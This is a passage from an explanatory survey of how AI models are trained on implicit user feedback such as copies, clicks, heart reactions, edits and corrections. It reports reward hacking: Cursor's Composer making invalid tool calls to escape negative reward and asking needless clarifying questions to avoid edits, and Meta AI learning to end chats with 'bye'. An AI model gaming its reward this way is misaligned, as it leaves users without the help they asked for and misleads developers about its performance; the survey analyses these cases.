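Variation between answers doesn't necessarily help separate satisfaction from propensity, the chance that a satisfied user copies the answer. Suppose users copy 27% of answers to factual questions and 9% of replies in casual chats. It might be that 60% of users are satisfied with each, and the propensities are 45% and 15%. Or the propensity could be 30% for both, with 90% of users satisfied with the factual answers and only 30% with the chat replies. A developer who wrongly believed the second explanation would train the assistant to treat good conversation as bad. ImplicitRM's formulas don't rule out this mistake, because its two networks take the same input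 and have symmetric targets. If the networks swapped outputs, they would fit the log just as well.

A developer needs evidence from outside the log to separate the factors. They could ask a random sample of users whether the answer helped. If 60% say yes and users copy 18% of answers, the propensity is 30%, assuming the people who reply are typical. Making the copy button larger for some users would show how much the propensity changes, but not its level.

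### Results on simulated copies

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets in which people or GPT-4 had rated each answer. They split the ratings at the median into satisfied and dissatisfied, simulated which answers users would copy, and hid the ratings from the methods during training. They scored each reward model by how much of the variation in the true labels it explained on unaltered test data, with 1 as a perfect score.

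| Dataset | Counting every missing copy as dissatisfaction | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM did best on all three by this measure, although another method had a lower average error on two of them. Most of the improvement comes from no longer counting missing copies as failures, a mistake that several older methods also avoid. The mistake matters more when satisfied users rarely act. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the naive approach was about 0.65 when 10% of satisfying answers got recorded feedback, and about 0.10 when 90% did.

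The researchers also used the reward models to train two small chat models to be safer. An AI judge rated 84% of Qwen2.5 7B's responses to harmful requests as safe after training with the naive reward model, 91% with the best of the other methods tested, and 93% with ImplicitRM. The judge counted refusals as safe, so this test doesn't measure whether users would find the answers more satisfying.

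The main weakness is the simulation. Wang and colleagues set each simulated user's probability of acting from the true label alone, then randomly hid or restored positive feedback to control how much of it remained. By that description, a good factual answer was no more likely to be copied than a good reply in a casual chat. The experiment therefore leaves out the difference that motivated the method, so it can't show whether ImplicitRM would separate satisfaction from propensity in real logs. ImplicitRM also treats every copy as a sign of satisfaction. The researchers acknowledge that misclicks would break this rule, and so would users who copy an answer to check it elsewhere.

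### Picks that happen somewhere else

ImplicitRM infers what users probably thought when no copy was recorded. Following users after they leave the chat is more direct. Iannelli and Ai (2026) did this in *Straight to the Product*, using a consumer panel whose members had agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

Iannelli and Ai looked at answers that named one of twenty large online retailers. The main analysis covers July to October 2026 and includes people who hadn't visited the store in the past week and hadn't named it before the assistant did. For answers that named a specific product at the store, they compared the person's behaviour over the next 24 hours with the same person's behaviour 14, 21 and 28 days earlier.

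| What the person did within a day | Earlier weeks, per 100 answers | After the answer, per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for the product's name | 0.4 | 9.3 |
| Opened any product page at the store | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Opened the named product's page at the store | 0.02 | 2.07 |

Iannelli and Ai call the last of these rates product follow-through. Its roughly hundredfold rise, from 0.02 to 2.07, is hard to explain by people's usual shopping habits. On 44% of the days when someone opened a product page at the store, they viewed a product from the answer the assistant had given them. When the researchers substituted a similar answer given to someone else, the match rate fell to 1.5%, so the products weren't simply popular ones. The results were similar for February to June.

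People who chat with an assistant may just be shopping more that day. To test this, the researchers found moments when the same person was equally active online but hadn't received an answer naming any of the stores. Visits to the product didn't rise around those moments.

Few of these visits would appear in an assistant's click log. Across all answers that recommended a store or product, 89% of store visits over the next day showed no sign of coming through the assistant's link, and 54% followed a web search. When someone searched just before their first visit, they typed the name of the recommended product 28% of the time, compared with 1% in earlier weeks. A retailer would record such a visit as ordinary search traffic.

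The 89% slightly overstates what a click log misses, because it includes visits that people would have made anyway. Of the extra visits alone, 81% showed no sign of the link. After an answer that named a specific product, the link accounted for 42.5% of the extra visits by people who hadn't been to the store in the past week, but only 16.8% of those by recent visitors. A developer who learned from link clicks alone would therefore underestimate how often recommendations work for people who already know the store. In ImplicitRM's terms, recent visitors have a lower propensity, and a low click rate among them is weak evidence about their satisfaction.

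WKBW's *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity but consumer trust still lags* reports findings from the company Product.ai that 86% of online shoppers who use AI said they check its recommendations elsewhere before buying. This may explain why users turn to search after getting a recommendation. If so, users who leave without clicking are often still considering the recommendation.

In this browsing data, about nine in ten answers that named a product led to neither a search for it nor a visit to its page at the store. Some users presumably decided against the product. Others may have bought it in a physical shop, planned to buy it later, or asked out of curiosity. Most of those who did search for the product didn't open its page at the named store that day, so they may have gone to a different store.

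The study is observational, so something else could have caused both the question and the visit, although people hadn't viewed the named products unusually often in the previous week. A causal test would randomise which product the assistant names, as in the previous section. The data also cover visits, not purchases, and people often looked at other products once they reached the store. Iannelli and Ai work at Scrunch AI, which sells tools for tracking how brands appear in AI answers and so benefits commercially from evidence that such answers matter. They give margins of error (1.7 to 2.4 points for the rise of about 2) but don't disclose the size of the panel, which they consider commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check how many people those margins are based on.

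A language model also matched pages to answers. A person who checked a sample without knowing the model's decisions agreed with 93% of its matches after an answer, and correcting for the errors lowered the rise only from 2.0 to 1.9 points. The person agreed less often with the model about which answers were recommendations, and would have called 29% of the answers it labeled recommendations only mentions.

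A developer could easily mistake ordinary visits to a brand's website for picks. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) found that many mentions of a brand refer to something the user already has, such as "your Netflix download". A visit to Netflix after such a mention is just an existing customer using the service. Among people with no recent contact with a brand, a recommendation was followed by a rise of 4.3 percentage points in Google searches for its name and 2.4 points in visits to its website.

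Follow-through is even harder to measure for a restaurant assistant, because the user may walk to a recommended restaurant without telling the assistant. A developer would need booking, payment or location data to detect the visit, and most users have good reason not to share these with a chat assistant.

### What counts as a rejection?

News reports sometimes present missing picks as rejections. The summary of Broderick (2026), *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*, cites new research finding that consumers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest. The summary doesn't name the study or explain what counted as rejecting a product, and the figure means very little without that definition.

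If every product a shopper doesn't buy counts as a rejection, someone who happily buys two of five suggested books has a rejection rate of 60%. The same rate would be real evidence of poor recommendations if shoppers had looked at each rejected product and said they didn't want it. A survey asking people how often they ignore an assistant's suggestions would measure something different, because people can't easily recall suggestions they never noticed.

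Before using such a figure, a developer should find out how many products each person saw, whether they noticed them, and what the researchers counted as a rejection. Without those details, the developer can't compare the six in ten with a click rate or use it to estimate how many users are dissatisfied.

### What the next message adds

If the user replies with a correction such as "No, somewhere with outdoor tables", the developer doesn't have to rely on a missing click.

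Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat comes from a free chat service whose users agreed to share their logs. In the LMSYS conversations, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, most of it negative. From the fifth message onwards, 24 of 25 messages in LMSYS and 85 of 86 in WildChat contained feedback. People who got a good answer early had probably left by then, so the long conversations are disproportionately the ones that needed repairs. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that assistants get worse as a conversation goes on.

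Follow-up messages can't fully make up for missing picks, because every conversation ends with an answer that gets no reply, whether the answer finally worked or the user gave up.

Labelling messages by hand is also too slow for millions of conversations. Liu and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, instead. In the fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. A newer model may do better, but the task is difficult for people too. Two of the researchers agreed well on whether a message contained feedback, but less well on which kind it was.

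They then tested whether complaints could improve an assistant. They collected exchanges in which a user had complained and had a stronger model rewrite each original answer twice, once with the complaint and once with only the user's original request. A reward model judged which rewrite was better. For the LMSYS exchanges, the rewrite that used the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, but only 19% when it wasn't.

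A likely explanation is that many complaints add a requirement the user hadn't mentioned. If a user asks only for dinner on Friday and then complains that the suggestions lack outdoor tables, a list of restaurants with outdoor tables answers the complaint well but is a worse answer to the original request, because it leaves out good places that would suit most people. Training on that list as the answer to the original request would teach the assistant to assume that everyone wants to sit outside. The complaint is much better evidence of what this user wanted that evening than of how the assistant should have answered at first.

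The training results fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues found that using the content of complaints improved a model's performance on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions. They also found that the simpler method of training a model towards answers that got praise and away from answers that got complaints can make it worse.

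The meaning of praise also depends on who gives it. In WildChat, the requests that came before praise were clearer and more demanding than average, which suggests users were praising good answers to hard questions. In LMSYS, these requests were of lower quality than average, partly because some users were encouraging the model to break its rules. A developer who tested a praise signal on WildChat might therefore trust it too much on LMSYS.

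### Mouse movements and gaze

A user who never clicks or replies still has to read the answer, so mouse and gaze data, which Chang and colleagues recorded, could supply some of the missing feedback. Their paid workers chose topics from Wikipedia, asked a chatbot at least three questions about each, and rated the answers, while the website logged both kinds of data about ten times a second. The workers completed 1,336 tasks, about half of which showed two answers side by side.

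The researchers trained a model to predict which of the two answers a worker would prefer, with these results:

| Information the model used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The text only | 55% |
| Reading behaviour, without mouse data | 61% |
| Reading behaviour, without gaze data | 63% |
| Reading behaviour, with both | 64% |

People tended to prefer the answer they had read further into and spent longer on. The mouse was most useful for long answers, because workers had to move it into the text box to scroll. With short answers, mouse position was only weakly related to where they looked, and the model relied more on gaze.

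A user who lingers over the description of the Thai place in the dinner list is probably more interested in it than one who scrolls past. But the first user might also be rereading a confusing sentence. Only 27 workers did 80% of the tasks that produced the data, and they were reading about encyclopedia topics rather than choosing where to eat.

Chang and colleagues next used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers from before and after training, using a scale of 1 to 10. Predictions from the text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, and predictions that used the mouse but not gaze raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, possibly because the webcam's estimates were noisy.

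Training on the workers' own stated preferences raised the score by only 0.11. This doesn't show that mouse movements are better evidence than asking people, because a difference in training method may explain much of the gap. The researchers used a different method for the stated preferences because these didn't include how confident each worker was. All of these gains are small on a ten-point scale, and another language model did the scoring. In a check with 30 questions, the model gave the same score to training on text alone and training on text, mouse and gaze together, while human judges clearly preferred the combination.

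The method also has a practical drawback: the reward model that Chang and colleagues trained needs a record of someone reading an answer in order to score it, while an ordinary reward model can score answers that no user has seen. A developer therefore has to show new answers to users before scoring them.

The loss of privacy is harder to justify for gaze tracking than for mouse tracking. Gaze tracking requires a webcam pointed at the user's face, and in this experiment it added about one and a half percentage points of accuracy and made the trained models worse. Mouse tracking is less intrusive but much easier to hide. A website can record mouse movements without a camera or a permission prompt, so most users would never know unless the developer told them. The workers in this experiment had consented to the recording, but Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies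 to track people who haven't.

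## How deployed assistants are updated from live choices

Recorded picks change an assistant only when a developer trains on them. In a deployed product, the assistant shows a recommendation, and the developer records what the user does and computes a reward. Training then adjusts the assistant to earn more reward, and the loop repeats with the adjusted assistant.

Each version of the assistant determines what data the next one can learn from. If it recommends a Thai restaurant, the developer sees how the user responds to that recommendation but not how the same user would have responded to a ramen bar.

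Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, studied small assistants that do everyday office work and get one evaluation per task. They found that learning from a single evaluated attempt can leave better approaches untried. Their method restarts the task from a saved copy, makes extra attempts, and has the model score these itself, using the user's one evaluation as a reference point. This could work when the task consists of files that a computer can copy. A dinner recommendation can't be restarted from a saved copy, so an assistant can learn whether someone would choose a ramen bar only by recommending it.

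### Bandit algorithms

Deciding when to recommend the ramen bar is a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes the trade-off as one between exploration and exploitation (choosing the option that looks best so far). Researchers usually judge an algorithm by its regret, which is how much reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

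Thompson sampling is a popular bandit algorithm. Suppose the assistant names one restaurant at a time and the user either accepts it or doesn't. The version in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) would then work as follows:

1. Start by treating every acceptance rate between 0 and 100% as equally plausible for each restaurant.
2. For each restaurant, draw a random acceptance rate from the distribution $\text{Beta}(S+1, F+1)$, where $S$ is the number of acceptances so far and $F$ is the number of failures.
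3. Recommend the restaurant with the highest draw.
4. Add 1 to that restaurant's $S$ if the user accepts, or to its $F$ if not, and repeat for the next user.

Suppose 40 of 100 users accepted the Thai place and 1 of 4 accepted the ramen bar. The average of each Beta distribution is $(S+1)/(S+F+2)$, which gives about 40% for the Thai place and 33% for the ramen bar. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the highest average, would keep recommending the Thai place and might never switch, even if the ramen bar is better. Thompson sampling recommends the ramen bar about 34% of the time, because four tries leave its true acceptance rate very uncertain.

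Thompson sampling explores less as evidence accumulates. If 10 of 40 users have accepted the ramen bar, the algorithm recommends it only about 5% of the time. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) explains that the Beta distribution becomes more concentrated around its average as the counts grow, so a weak option rarely gets the highest draw.

Thompson sampling also avoids wasting tries on options that are clearly worse. In an example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), it chooses the three options about 82%, 0% and 18% of the time. An algorithm that explored completely at random would keep trying the second option, even though it was very unlikely to be the best given the data.

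Thompson sampling counts a missing pick as a failure, which the previous section showed is often wrong. If the log records the same share of successes for every restaurant, all the acceptance rates are too low by the same proportion, and the best restaurant still ranks first. But if the ramen bar takes bookings only by phone, its successes won't appear in the log, and the algorithm will gradually stop recommending it.

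A single acceptance rate per restaurant also doesn't reflect what each user asked for. Contextual bandits include the request and other circumstances in the prediction. *OLIVIA* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that choose a series of actions. It leaves the language model unchanged and updates only a small layer that scores the available actions. The feedback covers only the action the agent takes.

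### Dueling bandits

Sometimes an assistant shows two options and the user picks one. A dueling bandit algorithm learns from which option wins each comparison instead of from separate acceptance rates. A dueling version of Thompson sampling could work like this:

1. For each pair of restaurants, count how often users picked each one over the other. Five restaurants make ten pairs.
2. For each pair, draw a plausible win rate from a Beta distribution based on those counts.
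3. Choose the restaurant that beats the most others according to these draws.
4. Draw new win rates for the other restaurants against it, and choose the one with the highest as its opponent.
5. Show the two in random order, record the pick, and update the count for that pair.

The opponent is usually either a strong restaurant or one with few comparisons so far, so the algorithm rarely tests restaurants that keep losing. But picks between pairs, like all comparisons, can't show whether either restaurant was good. Each comparison also uses one of the user's two options on a restaurant that may be worse.

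*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley et al., 2024) points out that ordinary RLHF can also be seen as a dueling bandit, since the model writes two answers and a person chooses between them. But developers can't keep a count for every possible pair of written answers, so they usually have to change the language model itself to assign more probability to answers like those that did well.

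### When is a suggestion worth showing?

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updates its Tab feature from users' live choices. As a programmer types, Tab predicts the next edit and can show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Bad suggestions interrupt programmers' work, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

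They illustrate their reward with a simple example:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The programmer accepts the suggestion | +0.75 |
| The programmer rejects the suggestion | −0.25 |
| The model shows nothing | 0 |

If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gives an average reward of 0.15, while showing one with a 10% chance gives −0.15. The model gets the most reward by making suggestions only when the chance is above 25%. To set the threshold at 15% instead, a developer would use rewards of +0.85 for an accepted suggestion and −0.15 for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

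A simpler approach is to train a second model to predict acceptance and hide suggestions that score too low. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis which found that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, hid suggestions that scored below 15% on a filter with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so it used a policy gradient method. The policy is the model's rule for choosing actions, and the method estimates how to change it to increase the average reward:

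$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is the model's action, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes that action. Training makes an action more likely if it earned a positive reward and less likely if it earned a negative one, in proportion to the size of the reward. If programmers accept a certain kind of suggestion one time in four, the one reward of 0.75 cancels the three rewards of −0.25. The model never has to calculate the acceptance rate explicitly.

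The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of chances to make suggestions, programmers accepted about as many in total as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions. For example, if programmers accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49.

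A restaurant assistant could use a similar reward to decide whether to name a place or say it doesn't know enough. But the 25% threshold is based on the judgment that a rejected suggestion does a third as much harm as an accepted one does good. That may be reasonable for a line of code that a programmer can ignore, but a bad restaurant recommendation can ruin an evening, so the restaurant assistant's threshold should probably be higher.

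### Why old data goes stale

The policy gradient formula is correct only if the actions come from the model the developer is updating. Data from that model is called on-policy. An update changes how the model behaves, so logs collected earlier contain people's reactions to the old model.

Suppose an update makes the restaurant assistant start recommending a tapas bar it rarely recommended before. The old log contains few user responses to the tapas bar, so the developer can't find out whether the change was a mistake by continuing to train on that log. The developer could in principle weight the old data using propensities. But if the old assistant recommended the tapas bar 1% of the time and the new one does so 50% of the time, each old recommendation of it would count 50 times, and the estimate would depend on chance variation in a few picks.

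Cursor deploys new versions of Tab throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Most other language model providers release a new model only every few months, according to Jackson and colleagues.

Evidence from Meta also supports using fresh data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained two models from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest model and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, engagement per active user was 10.6% higher with the model trained on fresher conversations, and the share of people using it was 1.6% higher. The experiment isolates the effect of fresher conversations on the engagement Meta was trying to increase, though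 engagement isn't the same as usefulness.

### Composer and its reward hacks

In 2026 Cursor extended live training to Composer, an agent that carries out larger coding tasks by reading files, running commands and making edits. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version for regressions and deploys it if the results are good.

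In an A/B test, edits by the updated Composer 1.5 remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The updated model also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in those messages. Cursor doesn't give the underlying rates or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how much these small changes matter. Still, an edit that survives is better evidence than an accepted suggestion, because the programmer has had time to notice problems.

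Rewards are also harder to assign for an agent's work. If Composer takes thirty actions before a user complains, the complaint doesn't show which action was wrong. Jackson and colleagues expect this to become more common as agents work for hours without supervision. Feedback will arrive less often, but it should be clearer because the user will be judging a finished result.

Composer also developed two forms of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the instructions the agent uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. This may have happened because training makes punished actions less likely, which leaves more probability for actions that escape punishment. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid tool calls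 as negative examples.

The second hack came from a reward based partly on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions can help when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward to stabilise its behaviour.

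Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing. This works as intended because a programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing, but Composer's users have asked for work, so doing nothing is a failure. Similarly, a restaurant assistant that lost reward for bad recommendations but never for questions could keep asking about budget, parking and spice tolerance until the user gave up.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely in live training than in simulations but less likely to go undetected, because real users notice when an assistant doesn't help them. They say that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must produce a better model. This is true almost by definition, but both hacks happened because the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Cursor caught the second hack by monitoring the rate of edits, which suggests that users' reactions aren't a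 sufficient safeguard.

### Training on heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's general chatbot, Meta AI, on the heart emoji that users give its messages. A user presses and holds a message and chooses a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. Han and colleagues call this implicit feedback, but users give hearts on purpose, so they are closer to a thumbs-up than to a click.

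The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. A user whose share of hearted messages on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The equivalent figure for thumbs-up was 5%, and thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds. These correlations don't show that making messages more likely to earn hearts would bring more users back.

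Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the chance that a user would give a response a heart. They collected a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, and labelled every response by whether it got a heart. Because hearts are rare, they increased the share of hearted responses to 10%. This labelling treats almost every message a user didn't react to as a negative example, including good answers from people who never use emoji.

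Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta saw in live tests. However, Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to increase the score, so the result couldn't show whether the score would still predict hearts after such training.

Han and colleagues next trained three versions of the chatbot. All three used a reward for helpfulness with a weight of 0.7 and a reward for safety with a weight of 0.3, both based on the judgments of expert annotators. Only the weight on hearts differed:

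| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The live test covered at least a million prompts for each version. The 28% increase was small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The researchers' margins of error imply a true increase of roughly 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and 1% to 19% for the moderate one. These ranges may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user can send many.

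Safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. One reason is that people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it should refuse. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to limit the decline. They write in their summary that training on hearts maintained helpfulness and safety. That is hard to reconcile with the 16% fall in the helpfulness score of the version that got the 28% increase.

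Most visibly, the chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The aggressive version also began to end conversations for no reason with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye.

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation they enjoyed, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this correlation, and training then rewarded the assistant for saying goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. For example, such an assistant might wish the user a wonderful dinner instead of asking whether they eat shellfish.

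Han and colleagues limited the hack by choosing the lower weight, but "bye" still became almost three times as common in the moderate version. They suggest it would be better to reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. Adding the scores, as they did, lets a large gain in hearts make up for a loss in helpfulness.

Nie and colleagues used reactions more cautiously for Meta's AI characters. They tested five signals: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only continuation and thumbs-up, which they used to select training examples. Their main reward came from trained annotators, because users' signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

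That reward also failed when Nie and colleagues optimized the chatbot for it too strongly. In one version, the reward model trained on user conversations scored the new responses higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement per active user was 2.9% lower. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large disagreement between the two reward models, as a warning that the chatbot is exploiting errors in the reward.

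### Learning from what users change

A heart or an accepted suggestion only evaluates what the assistant produced. When a user edits a draft, the developer also sees a version that the user presumably prefers. Coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced in 2012, treats the edited version as better than the original without assuming that it is perfect. Tucker and colleagues adapted the idea to language models:

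1. The model writes a draft.
2. The user accepts it or edits it.
3. If the user edits it, the developer records that the edited version beat the draft.
4. Training uses this comparison to update the model, which then writes the next draft.

The theory depends on how much each edit helps. If $y$ is the draft, $\bar{y}$ the edited version, $y^*$ the best possible response and $R$ the value each has for the user, Tucker and colleagues call an edit $\alpha$-informative when

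$$R(\bar{y}) - R(y) \geq \alpha\,[R(y^*) - R(y)]$$

Suppose a draft is worth 40, the best response is worth 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.25. The edit must then close at least a quarter of the 60-point gap, so it must be worth at least 55.

This condition limits how bad the drafts can be. If edits always close at least a quarter of the gap between a draft and the best response, that gap is at most four times the improvement users make. The model always offers the draft it scores highest, so whenever a user improves on it, the model must have scored the better version no higher than the draft. As training corrects these errors, users find less to improve and the drafts approach the best response. The proof also allows for some edits that make a draft worse, which weakens the guarantee.

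Edits can introduce answers that the model wouldn't have produced. With dueling bandits, the user can only pick the better of two options from the system. If a user tells the restaurant assistant "we went to the dumpling place on the corner instead", the developer learns about a restaurant that the assistant didn't show.

Tucker and colleagues tested the method with simulated users, each a language model already trained for the task. GPT-4 judged the resulting summaries better than the original model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% after training on picks between two of the model's own summaries. For a general assistant, the figures were 59% and 54%. The method still worked when more than a third of the supposed improvements were actually worse. But real users may make different mistakes, such as always removing a true but unwelcome caveat.

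Dong, Liang and colleagues (*Echo*, 2026) used a related approach in a real product, Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy. When the assistant receives a request for a completion, Echo records the code before and after the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves elsewhere or changes the surrounding code, then treats whatever is between the two recorded sections as the correct answer. A language model cuts this down to the part the programmer needed at the time of the request, and another check removes faulty or unsafe code. Training then makes the assistant more likely to produce the remaining code directly.

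Over five months, programmers at Tencent Cloud went from accepting 25.7% of suggestions to accepting 35.7%. Acceptance also rose among outside users, from 25.0% to 37.6%, which means the assistant hadn't merely learned one company's habits. The researchers changed several parts of the system during those months, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from learning from the final code and how much from better filtering.

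In Echo, the assistant also has to learn when to suggest nothing. With 50,000 training examples, the best mix had one example with no code for every ten with code. Adding more examples with no code made the assistant suggest code too rarely, much as too high a threshold would in Tab.

The final version isn't always what the user would have preferred. Dong and colleagues warn that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick workaround. Similarly, someone may book a pizzeria because the Thai place was full. An assistant that learned only from the booking would treat the pizzeria as the better answer.

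### Which corrections should change the default?

Written corrections can explain what was wrong, but training on them can backfire, as it would if one user's request for outdoor tables became the default. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, address this with a method called SLIFT, which separates each message into parts and sorts them by how they relate to the original request:

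| Type | Definition | Reply to the dinner list | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | Something every valid answer needed | "The second place closed last year" | Changes the default behaviour |
| Spec | A compatible extra that some valid answers lack | "Somewhere with outdoor tables" | Teaches when to make an optional change |
| Null | Nothing reliable to learn for this request | "Now write me a poem" | Makes no change |

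A language model sorted the parts of real conversations and classed about 19% as fixes, 43% as extras, and 38% as offering nothing to learn from. If that sorting is right, a developer who treated every reply as a correction to the default answer would be wrong about most of them.

SLIFT trains two small add-ons to the same language model, called the Generalist and the Specialist. The Generalist learns from users' corrections, using a method based on *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026). The original model is given the logged answer and the user's correction, and calculates how likely each next word should be. Training then moves the Generalist towards those probabilities without showing it the correction, so that it behaves as if the correction had been in its input from the start. An extra training term keeps its other behaviour close to the original model's.

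The Specialist sees the request and the Generalist's answer, and decides whether to keep the answer or suggest an addition. If the user wants a restaurant for a sunny lunch with a dog, the Specialist might suggest mentioning outdoor tables. For an ordinary dinner request, it should leave the answer alone.

On a benchmark with simulated users, SLIFT raised one model's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while the best competing method reached 49.6. It raised a second model's score from 49.8 to 53.2, but sending both fixes and extras to the Generalist reduced that to 51.1. Learning when to leave an answer alone mattered even more on an instruction-following test, where training the Specialist only on cases that needed a change lowered its score from 69.7 to 57.6.

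Real feedback was less useful than simulated feedback. When Li and colleagues trained the second model on real conversations, it beat the logged answers only about one percentage point more often than before. A language model rated 97% of the simulated feedback as fully usable (relevant, specific and something the assistant could act on), but only 50% of the real feedback. Methods that look good with simulated users may therefore improve a deployed assistant much less.

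### What each signal can teach

A developer of a restaurant assistant could collect all of these signals, but each would teach it something different.

| Signal | What it can teach | What it can't teach |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of one named restaurant | When a recommendation is worth making | What the user wanted instead |
| A pick between two restaurants | Which of the two appealed more | Whether either was good |
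| A booking that the user keeps | Whether the choice survived second thoughts | Which part of a long conversation helped |
| A heart on the reply | What kind of reply users respond to warmly | Whether the restaurant suited them |
| A replacement that the user names | An option the assistant missed | Whether it was a preference or a compromise |
| A written correction | What was wrong, and sometimes why | What users who say nothing think |

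Combining signals can fill some of these gaps. If heart reactions go up while users keep fewer of their bookings, the assistant has probably become more charming without giving better advice. But the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each signal, and Meta's experiment shows how much the result can depend on those weights.

Live signals also haven't replaced other kinds of training. Cursor trained the later Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, the agent removes a feature from a working program and then rebuilds it, with automatic tests providing the reward. Similarly, the developer of a restaurant assistant could check that each place exists, is open on Friday and has a free table, without waiting for a user to find out.

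## When people pick what they do not want and the system learns to supply it

A developer who rewards an assistant when users pick its recommendations assumes that people choose what they prefer. Economists call this assumption revealed preference. The utilities in a multinomial logit and most of the rewards in the previous section depend on it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that online platforms rely on it almost everywhere and that it is often wrong.

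Suppose the user books the Thai restaurant and regrets it that evening. The assistant may have called the place quiet when it has a DJ on Fridays. The user may not have known that the kitchen closes at nine. All five restaurants may have been poor. Or the user may have been trying to save money until a photo of the tasting menu tempted them to spend more.

An assistant can correct a bad description, supply a missing fact or search harder for good restaurants. Impulse is harder to deal with, because a user who knows everything relevant can still pick something and regret it.

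### Did listeners dislike half of what they clicked?

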